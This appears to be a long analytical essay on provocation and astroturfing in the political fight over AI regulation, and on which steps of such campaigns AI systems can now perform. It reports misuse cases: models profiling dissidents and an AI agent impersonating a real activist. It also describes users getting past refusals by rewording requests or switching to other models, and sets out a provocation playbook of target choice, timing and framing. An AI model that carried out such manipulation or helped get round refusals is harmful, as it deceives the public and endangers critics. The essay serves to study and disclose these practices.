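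Hostile coverage doesn't prove that it changed anyone's mind. Opinion on new licences moved against the group's demand between May and July 2023, mostly among Conservative voters, but had returned to about where it started by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the more likely cause was the government's arguments about energy security, in which it used Just Stop Oil as a foil. Without establishing cause either, Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, found that both the media's framing and the activists' tactics were associated with how people judged climate activism, and that these judgments were associated with people's willingness to support climate action at some cost to themselves.

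Naming a disliked group may be enough to make people want the law to treat it more harshly. When Berglund and colleagues asked in 2023 about "non-violent but disruptive protest, such as blocking a road", without naming a group, 29% of people favoured prison and 39% favoured a minor punishment or none. In a 2024 survey, a majority approved of the sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists, some of whom had received four or five years. The comparison is loose because the questions and dates differ, but it suggests that a provoker who wants tougher protest laws would win more support by talking about an unpopular group than about protest in general.

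Research on Black Lives Matter protests suggests that people judge how dangerous a crowd is partly by how it is policed. So thirty officers in riot gear outside the data centre would make the residents look threatening before anybody touched the fence.

### Choosing the moment

There is good evidence that governments time unpopular acts to avoid attention. In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, Ruben Durante and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2018) compared the dates of Israeli attacks on Palestinians with American television news. Israeli attacks were more likely just before days when a predictable event, such as a major political or sporting event, dominated the news. This pattern applied to attacks that risked civilian casualties and could be postponed with little disadvantage. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern.

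Presidents seem to time executive orders, which they can issue without a vote in Congress, in a similar way. Milena Djourelova and Ruben Durante (2022), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, studied about four decades of these orders in the United States. Presidents were more likely to sign them the day before a busy news day, but only when the opposing party controlled at least part of Congress and was likely to complain. The pattern held for events the White House could have foreseen but not for surprises, which suggests planning. Both studies infer the intention from a pattern in the dates, without a document that states it.

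Timing is harder for someone who provokes critics than for a president who wants an embarrassing order to go unnoticed, because the provoker also wants the public to notice the critics' reaction. If the company insulted the residents on the eve of a national election, few people would notice, but few would see the photograph either if the residents cut the fence the next morning. The provoker would need the critics to stay angry for several days and then lose control when the news was quiet. Critics who plan their own protests have more control over timing. Civil rights organisers in the South often marched in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news.

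The date of the decision may matter more than the news cycle. Support for banning new oil licences recovered within two years, which would be too late for a permit that the county board decides in six weeks. Some effects last longer. The riots of April 1968 still seem to have affected votes that November, and voters who registered after the Los Angeles riot were still taking part in elections twelve years later, mostly as Democrats.

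### Who is watching

Studies of protest have repeatedly found that people judge a crowd partly by its members' race, ethnicity or politics. In Britain, 33% of Labour voters had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil, compared with 4% of Conservatives. A provoker gains little from people who already despised its critics. It has more to gain from the critics' lukewarm supporters, and there is some evidence that the critics can easily lose them. In Dasch and colleagues' American experiment, people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the protesters' tactics than people who did not.

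The public also excuses more when it thinks the critics had good reason to act. Public acceptance of protesters' violence grew substantially during the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, a city with a long history of peaceful protest. A study of those protests found that limited repression was associated with less support for violence, but repression that people considered excessive was associated with more. This is consistent with the evidence on when action against critics backfires, and it limits how harshly a provoker can act against them.

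People who live far away and can't tell one faction from another are most likely to blame critics who hurt someone or damage something after a provocation that looks trivial. The provoker also benefits if hostile politicians and newspapers tell most of the story and a decision is due soon. The evidence is strongest on the critics' own conduct, where experiments and voting records mostly agree, and weakest on timing, where nobody has shown that a well-chosen day shifts the blame. In the payoff condition, these factors affect q, the chance that the audience blames the critics for an overreaction.

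By this standard, a town of nine thousand people is a poor place to try it. Members of the county board probably know the hydrologist, may drink from the same aquifer, and can ask a neighbour who was at the gate. A legislator three hundred miles away who has seen one photograph of a cut fence and heard that AI's critics are extremists would be much easier to convince.

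## Has provocation already been used in the political fight over AI?

In the spring of 2026, posts by an X account called John Doomer could have helped persuade a legislator that AI's critics were extremists. ("Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity.) The account described AI's supporters as "assimilated", put the apocalypse less than a year away, and answered one warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, reported that in June the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, connected the account to Build American AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for the industry.

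Build American AI is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited money for election spending as long as it acts independently of candidates). Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reports that Leading the Future's network has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Leading the Future opposes regulations it thinks would constrain AI innovation. Lorenz and Johnston also connected Build American AI to a second account, "Doomers are dumb", which mocked the people John Doomer claimed to represent.

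### How strong is the John Doomer case?

"Connected" could mean that Build American AI wrote the posts, paid a contractor who wrote them, or knew somebody who did. Obsolete doesn't say which, or give the evidence for the link. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that opposes the super PAC, published a newsletter titled *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*. The headline makes a much stronger claim than the text, which says only that the accounts have ties to "people connected to" the super PAC.

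According to the same newsletter, almost nobody amplified the accounts' content except Leading the Future's affiliates, including Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's leaders, and Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. But the newsletter's examples are insulting memes and attacks on lawmakers, which sound more like the mocking account than like John Doomer. People also share posts without knowing who wrote them. And if hardly anyone outside the super PAC's circle shared these posts, they probably didn't reach many of the voters and officials whose opinions mattered.

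Leading the Future has admitted that one of its vendors used a different platform, an AI-written news site described below, but neither Obsolete nor the Tech Oversight Project quotes any admission about John Doomer. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". In June it added that the Brockmans had given money personally, and that the company does not direct the super PAC or have visibility into its operations.

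The separation is less complete than that suggests. According to reporting collected by Obsolete, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, helped set up Leading the Future, though he says he has no part in its daily operations or decisions. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, a description OpenAI disputes. None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about John Doomer.

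Some of the account's posts are hard to read as anything but jokes, such as those boasting of mailing dryer lint to tech companies' headquarters to sabotage the cooling in their data centres. The rifle is harder to defend as satire. Satire also depends on readers recognising it, and a stranger who saw one screenshot would have had little reason to suspect that the account had links to the industry it was attacking.

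If the link is real, John Doomer is an impersonation account. The operator of such an account doesn't have to wait for real critics to overreact, so p, the chance of an overreaction, rises to nearly 1. But the operator's posts are a permanent public record that it has to keep from being traced back to it, and a fake extremist may still make the real moderates look sensible.

"Doomers are dumb" is closer to ordinary provocation, because mockery can goad real people into saying something foolish. Neither Obsolete nor the Tech Oversight Project reports that either account provoked a critic into acting rashly.

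### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Inquirer (2026) reported that Lehane and other industry insiders blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers".

Blaming critics for an attack is very different from causing one, and there is no sign that anybody in the industry wanted this attack or had anything to do with it. Lehane may have believed what he said, since someone had just thrown a firebomb at his colleague's house. He could also be partly right, because violent language might encourage a violent person. But "doomers" covers everyone from people who post about rifles to people who want companies to publish safety tests. Blaming them all for one person's attack is like the data centre company blaming sixty residents for a fence that three of them had cut.

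*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes how David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had already told the public in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind hostility to AI. Like the Brazilian officials' warnings about rabble-rousers, this claim could make it easier to hold a whole movement responsible for one firebomb.

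John Doomer posted the rifle picture two weeks before the attack. Lorenz and Johnston point out that people associated with the super PAC later blamed attacks on Altman on the same sort of language the account used. Obsolete offers no evidence that the attacker saw the post, or that the people who blamed doomers knew about the account, though the sequence could look planned, as events around the Gulf of Tonkin incident did to North Vietnamese officials. If Lorenz and Johnston are right about the link, the safest conclusion is that somebody in the industry's political network helped produce a little of the rhetoric that others in it condemned.

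### A news site without reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen asking for comment on a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen wrote from a generic address, gave the story's loaded title in advance, and would accept only written answers. Calvin sent a screenshot to Johnston, who investigated Chen's publication, The Wire by Acutus, and published the findings in Model Republic as *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, so it is a participant in this fight as well as one of the main sources on it.

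Acutus had published 94 articles in under four months, on subjects from nuclear energy to Senate races, and some attacked critics of the AI industry. It had no bylines or named editors. Johnston ran every article through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three articles as human-written.

AI detectors make mistakes, but the site's code is stronger evidence. It contained an editing form with a field for background information "for the AI to use" when writing the story, and a button that generated a draft. The site also left its editing records public. They show that an automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 stories as needing revision, and that Acutus published them anyway. Somebody typically published a story ten seconds after settling the last problem the reviewer had raised.

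It is less certain who paid for the attacks on critics. Johnston found links to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes the firm's former staff as campaigning against AI laws and puts the super PAC Leading the Future at the forefront of that effort. The super PAC replied that it had not known about Acutus, that a vendor seemed to have used the site "without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. Model Republic goes further in its headline, saying that "OpenAI's super PAC" appears to be funding the site, although OpenAI says that the super PAC isn't its own.

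Most of what Acutus did was astroturfing rather than provocation, because a hostile article is useful to its sponsor even if critics ignore it. The email to Calvin is more ambiguous. A loaded headline and a demand for written answers could have drawn an irritated reply for the site to quote. There is no evidence that anyone intended this, and the email could just as well have been a badly designed form letter. Calvin's calm response led to the site's exposure.

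### Who attacked the safety advocates?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts received 173 million views in under three weeks. Hostile posts about people who warn of AI's dangers also multiplied, and Johnston (2026) tried to find out where they came from in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

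Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism (a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work) a "doomer cult", or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and other anti-regulation groups, or to people around them. Johnston also found heavy posting from commentators with no known ties to the industry, and from some people on the left who think safety fears are industry hype.

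This is good evidence that industry insiders and their political allies took a large part in the attacks, but weaker evidence that they created the hostility. Johnston searched for particular arguments and then studied the accounts that promoted them, so his figures don't measure what share of all hostile posts came from insiders. The spike doesn't prove that insiders created the hostility either, because sincere opponents would also have spoken up in the week when many people were reading Coxon's posts. Much of this campaigning was also open, and readers can allow for a venture capital firm's interests when it criticises regulation under its own name.

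Some of the support was harder to recognise as paid. Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic, found that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to share articles about AI, mostly without saying so. Dowdell traced their links to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays people for each click or sign-up, and counted at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

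Several of these campaigns attacked "AI doomers", but others attacked OpenAI and Anthropic for being "woke". That doesn't look like one plan with one client. Companies that sell chips, companies that build AI models and politicians close to the president all have different interests, and Urban Legend works for all sorts of clients. (A separate network of fake accounts, which defended Nvidia's chief executive, appears in Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*.)

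An agency made a similar offer to Lorenz, who reported in WIRED in May 2026 that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. An employee of one agency said it was running the campaign for Build American AI.

Build American AI also says that more than 500,000 people have signed up as "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or roughly a dollar a name. Most of the supporters seem to be real people, unlike Michael Chen, but some may have misunderstood what they were joining. One advertisement read "Congress must act now", although the group has never said in detail what it wants Congress to do.

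### Money on the safety side

Supporters of stricter AI rules have rich backers too. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safety regulation and opposes Leading the Future. Transformer points out that Public First Action presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, a technology company worth $380 billion.

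The two camps also advertise in much the same way. Each sends money to one super PAC that courts Democrats and another that courts Republicans. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's movement and another praising a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Koltai found that groups funded by Public First Action also switched between supporting and criticising Trump, depending on the voters they wanted to reach. None of the advertisements she describes from either side mentions AI.

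A larger accusation is that safety groups have manufactured the public's alarm. A report by the Bull Moose Project, quoted in a newspaper article that bubbles.town reproduces, describes a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It says the network has spent $5.9 billion so far, and that more than $611 million has gone to candidates, groups that don't disclose their donors, and AI safety organisations. The blogger who quotes the article calls it deceptive. At least the $5.9 billion figure needs care, because Coefficient Giving also funds much work on global health and other causes unrelated to AI.

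Other critics of the safety movement focus on its motives. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that supposedly neutral experts are using government ties, industry allies and media pressure to make themselves overseers of AI. Its main target is METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic would like METR to work inside AI companies as an evaluator. Wilcox's *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (2026) accuses Anthropic of amplifying fear to rig the industry's rules in its favour.

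These accusations identify real conflicts of interest. Regulation that suits Anthropic could hurt its competitors, and Moskovitz was an early investor in the company as well as a major funder of the safety movement. But a company can sincerely hold a fear it profits from, and a message spread by donations can be true. Coxon anticipated the charge in his resignation, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Obsolete argues that no paid campaign could have won him so many readers in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have bought itself a better image. That seems right about the size of the response, though money may still have helped build a receptive audience.

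The same standard has to apply to the other camp. Being paid by Andreessen Horowitz doesn't make somebody's argument against regulation false, and many people agree with it without being paid. Hiding the payment is worse, because the audience can't take it into account. Even so, three of the articles that Urban Legend's influencers promoted took a cautious or pro-safety position on AI, so the camps aren't perfectly separate.

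None of these investigations describes a safety-side equivalent of John Doomer, meaning a fake AI enthusiast who makes the industry look monstrous. There may not be one, but the investigations could also have missed it, because the Midas Project did much of the investigating and has mostly looked at the industry.

### Advertising that wants people to be angry

Some AI start-ups openly use provocation to sell their products. In 2024 Artisan, which makes software for sales teams, put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans". The following year Friend, which sells an AI companion worn as a pendant, covered much of the New York subway with posters that passengers soon defaced. Its founder, Avi Schiffmann, told the trade magazine Adweek that he had left white space on the posters because he knew New Yorkers hated AI and he wanted them to comment.

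Schiffmann's statement is a clearer admission of intent than anything in the John Doomer case, but he is admitting to something closer to rage bait, since Friend doesn't need anyone to think worse of the people who write on its ads. Such advertising may also make work harder for the industry's political groups, who have to persuade some of the same angry people that AI is good for them.

### Did any of this help the sponsors?

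The best test so far is the open attack by Leading the Future, a super PAC, on Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a law regulating AI companies and was running for Congress. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the super PAC spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary before the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. These were ordinary attack advertisements rather than provocations, but they show what can happen when an AI industry group publicly attacks a critic.

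Bores made the attack part of his campaign. He warned that the spending would scare other politicians away from regulating AI, and he became nationally known as the underdog the industry was trying to crush. Groups partly funded by Anthropic then spent more than $10 million supporting him, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. The day before the vote, Piper wrote in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026) that Bores had gained support after Leading the Future attacked him.

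This fits Martin's two conditions for backfire. Voters could find out who was paying for the advertisements, and many probably thought it unfair for AI investors to spend millions punishing a man for regulating AI. But Bores's gains before the vote don't prove that Leading the Future would have done better by leaving him alone. The day after the primary, hashmag.gr's *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες* called the $27 million contest a draw between the two camps.

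Leading the Future could also benefit without winning in New York if a legislator in another state saw what happened to Bores and quietly dropped an AI bill. Election results wouldn't show that benefit. People describe the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which Lehane organised and for which Vlasto was the main spokesman, as having used roughly this strategy in earlier elections. Piper argues that it doesn't work for AI. One plausible reason is that far more voters have an opinion about AI than about cryptocurrency. Koltai cites polls that found distrust of AI among voters of both parties, so a politician whom the AI industry attacks may gain support from both.

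Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety ones well, but found that AI didn't seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Because the national swing was so large and the advertisements seldom mentioned AI, the results provide very little evidence about whether mocking or impersonating critics works.

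Attacks on safety advocates may have worked better on a smaller audience. Johnston thinks the campaign in September was working "in many ways". The White House's account shared a post saying that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as "a HOAX". White House officials may already have held these views. Many lawmakers called for regulation in the same weeks, so if the campaign persuaded anyone, it seems to have been people who were already close to the industry.

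Exposure has apparently done the sponsors only a little harm. Leading the Future lost a vendor, and the Tech Oversight Project told candidates to be ready to explain why they accept the super PAC's support. OpenAI had to say publicly that no outside political group speaks for it, but Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, says that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI's denials matter most to its own employees. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, so losing their trust could hurt the company more than a week of embarrassing press.

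## Which parts of such a campaign can AI systems carry out now?

In the political fight over AI, people planned the campaigns and used AI for some of the writing, as at The Wire by Acutus. Current AI systems could do more of the work, but they are much better at some of the five steps than at others. Researchers have tested some steps thoroughly and others hardly at all.

### Picking targets

Security services already use AI to choose which critics to watch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An Iranian unit used Claude, Anthropic's model, to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and selected 39 opposition accounts to monitor. Users in China had Claude score posts and news articles by political sensitivity and flag people for what the users called "control". Another user,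 whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese government, gave Claude messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to look for people who might have access to Uyghur army units in Syria. The profiles of these people noted who was short of money, separated from family or disillusioned.

The FBI needed informers and phone taps to learn this much about the Black Panthers. AI doesn't replace that kind of access, but people now post much of what they once said at meetings, and a model can read all of it. Anthropic describes a single Chinese office for religious affairs intelligence that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that once required many teams of analysts.

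These cases don't show how often the model chose the right people. Anthropic could see what users asked for and what they got, but not whether the 39 accounts were the ones that mattered. The users were also looking for people with influence or weaknesses, not people who anger easily. The angriest members of a residents' association are probably easier to find than a disillusioned fighter, though this is a guess, because they have usually posted the evidence of their anger themselves.

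### Predicting the reaction

A provoker would also want to predict how critics and the audience will respond, but older models simulated people poorly. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) cites a test of nine models on 22 American demographic groups, in which none accurately reproduced the groups' political opinions. In *Generative AI voting* (2026), models stood in for real voters, including in three American presidential elections, and their choices still showed biases and inconsistencies.

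One experiment comes closer to the provoker's problem because it predicted how one person would respond to one message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 political conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-4o to train a second model to predict how far a person's opinion would move. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most.

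This made two freely downloadable models about 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale of agreement. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The leading models of the time gained only about 0.6 points. The predictions were therefore useful, at least for weaker models, but they were about how people's opinions would change in a conversation they had agreed to have. It is unknown whether a model could predict equally well who will lose their temper.

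An operator may not need good forecasts if it can easily test different approaches on real people and keep the ones that work. The data centre company's system did this with its teasing replies, without any theory of why they helped.

### Provoking

The best field evidence on hostile content comes from X. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, showing some people more posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes and others fewer. According to Northeastern University, those who saw more felt about 2 points cooler towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, said that users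 basically couldn't notice the change.

This is good evidence that someone who controls a feed can sour people's feelings without their knowledge, but much weaker evidence about machine-written provocation. The experiment reordered existing posts without adding new ones, and it measured feelings about a whole party. Those feelings cooled by an average of two points, which is also far short of what would lead someone to cut a fence. However, a provoker needs only a few people in a crowd to overreact, and an average reveals little about those few.

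OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest real case of provocation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. According to the user, operators posted abusive replies to the dissident Hui Bo on X, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints that his replies broke the platform's rules. The user claimed that X restricted Hui Bo's account as a result. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had filed the complaints, but it found that X had restricted the account by 29 November 2025.

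If the user's claims are true, this operation went through all five steps. But there is little evidence that AI did the provoking. ChatGPT edited the paperwork, and the user also mentioned running Chinese AI models locally for tasks such as monitoring, profiling and translation. The operations employed at least hundreds of people, so the insults may well have come from human staff. Officials who write status reports also have a reason to claim success, as FBI field offices did.

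Anthropic describes a plan with some of the same elements. The user who searched for Uyghur contacts in Syria also planned mass complaints and a bot campaign against journalists from the Uyghur diaspora.

### Drawing the reaction

AI systems can persuade people to act as well as change their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments found no evidence of a correlation between the effects on attitudes and on behaviour, so a system that is good at changing minds may be no better than average at getting people to act.

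AI also did well at fundraising. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people who had talked to Claude or to a professional canvasser could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with conversations about something non-political, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude raised it by about 21 pence. Neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

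People can feel good about signing a petition or giving to charity, and the AI asked for the donation openly. But a provoker wants critics to do something they would normally refuse to do. Agents provocateurs usually manage this by first becoming trusted members of the group, which takes time.

AI systems can pose as a trusted friend. Anthropic found an operation, linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, that instructed an AI agent to act as a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators wanted to promote their movement and profile people inside Iran. AI has therefore already been used for infiltration, but Anthropic reports no attempt to persuade the contacts to say or do anything that would discredit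 them.

An operator can also fake a reaction instead of provoking a real one. The user in OpenAI's Chinese case suggested that some false complaints about dissidents included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence. Forging an outburst doesn't require the critic to lose their temper, and image generators have made it easy. But the critic can deny it, and the platform has a record of what they really posted.

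### Framing it for the audience

Researchers have measured persuasion better than any other part of the strategy. *Science* and *Nature* each published a large set of trials in December 2025. In the *Science* trials, Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position. They collected more than 91,000 conversations. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers estimated that a system designed for maximum persuasion would move it by 15.9.

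Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested, which included telling stories and appealing to people's moral values. Information about the individual added only about 0.4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Profiling every member of the county board might therefore do little to help a company persuade them.

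The most persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions overall, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both sets of trials, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of good ones. This is a drawback for a provoker, because a hydrologist can check a false claim about an aquifer.

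In the *Nature* trials, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, an AI argued for one of the two leading candidates. The abstract of *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that the AI shifted people's preferences by more than traditional video advertisements typically do. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that chatbots supporting right-wing positions gave less reliable facts. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

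Newer models have since been more persuasive than human experts. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and with professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Of the people who opposed the AI's position at the start, 48% supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

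This advantage depends on the AI's ability to write a lot quickly. Without restrictions, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words every 90 seconds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A comment under a news story is usually closer to the restricted condition. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid survey-takers who had no particular reason to leave.

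The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though that was still more than remained of the human persuaders' effect. The fading would matter little to a company with a permit vote in six weeks.

None of these trials tested whom people blame for a clash between a company and its critics, which is what q measures in the payoff condition. In the invented example, a rise in q of about nine points was enough to make provocation worthwhile. Given how many opponents changed sides after talking to the AI, a shift of that size looks achievable among people who will complete a conversation with it, though getting the board members to do so is the harder problem.

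### Speaking in many voices

An operator may want its version of events to seem to come from many unconnected people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that swarms of AI agents could create this impression. The agents in a swarm have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can operate across several platforms. Human-run troll farms such as the Internet Research Agency could do some of this, but more slowly and at greater cost.

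*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) grades such systems by how much they do on their own.

| Level | What the AI does | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content production | Writes, translates or varies messages for human operators | Common in the cases OpenAI and Anthropic report |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Supplies many distinct fake accounts, mostly under human direction | Several known networks |
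| Adaptive multi-agent campaigning | Changes messages or targets as people respond, with less supervision | Some components in use, but no clear evidence of large autonomous campaigns |
| Goal-revising swarm | Changes its own intermediate goals and redistributes tasks | Speculative |

They find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. Anthropic's cases fit this. A French advertising agency used one Claude account to supply about 70 fake news sites, and more than 250 fake commenters on X helped promote them. The agency sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. This operation looks like the second level. The MEK-linked operation went somewhat further, because its AI agent kept instructions in memory and could keep producing content without a person directing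 each session. A human committee still approved the work.

A swarm could also be used to harass critics. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe thousands of AI personas that send a critic tailored abuse and adjust it to the critic's responses, though they present this as a possibility rather than something they have observed. Unlike provocation, harassment could work without drawing an angry response, because the operator gets what it wanted if the critic quietly leaves public life.

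### Real people, machine-written posts

A campaign doesn't need fake accounts if real people will post its messages. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cyborg propaganda". An organiser uses an app to send supporters an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. An AI then writes a different message for each supporter, in something like their own voice, which they can post with a couple of taps. Readers see thousands of real people who seem to have reached the same opinion independently.

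Tools for parts of such a campaign already exist. Act.IL, an app for coordinating supporters' political messages, ran until 2022. A newer product, LogiVote, writes a unique comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Kunst and colleagues don't claim to show that such campaigns change opinion, and they take seriously the argument that the method could help people who are otherwise ignored on social media. The residents' association could use it as easily as the company could. But Kunst and colleagues think the commercial tools mostly favour whoever has the money to build and run the system.

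AI can write messages for almost nothing, but somebody still has to recruit each supporter, which is the expensive part. To help find supporters, some campaigns encourage users to report the political leanings of friends and neighbours. If a provoker used real supporters, the posts would be harder to recognise as a campaign. But the campaign would also be harder to keep secret, because anyone who received the instructions could show them to a reporter.

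### When the models refused

In October 2025 the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included faking complaints from foreign residents and stirring up anger over American tariffs to distract from relations with China. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

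Claude also refused some requests. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In another case, Claude objected to parts of a fabricated dossier on a Malaysian opposition politician, and the user negotiated milder wording.

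Refusals like these probably slow an operator down a little and make the result less extreme, but they can't stop one who has other models to use, as the Chinese user did. The small model that became as persuasive as GPT-4o in 2025 was also free to download, and a company can't refuse requests sent to a model running on someone else's computer.

### Most campaigns found few listeners

The campaign against Takaichi went ahead but reached almost nobody. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had at most four views each, and the campaign's most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

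Anthropic describes nine influence operations and says that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and got very little visible response. Anthropic rated the operations' reach on a scale from one to six. The highest rating was four, for the Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which broadcast daily on a local radio station. OpenAI found similarly uneven reach within a single Russian operation, where some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch got almost none. The difference seems to have come mainly from how popular the posting accounts were.

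These reports probably understate what AI can do, because they cover only the operations that the companies caught, some before they had built an audience. Also, none of the influence operations Anthropic reported used its strongest models. A stronger model would not necessarily have helped the French agency, though, since it would have improved articles that nobody was reading.

### Attention is the bottleneck

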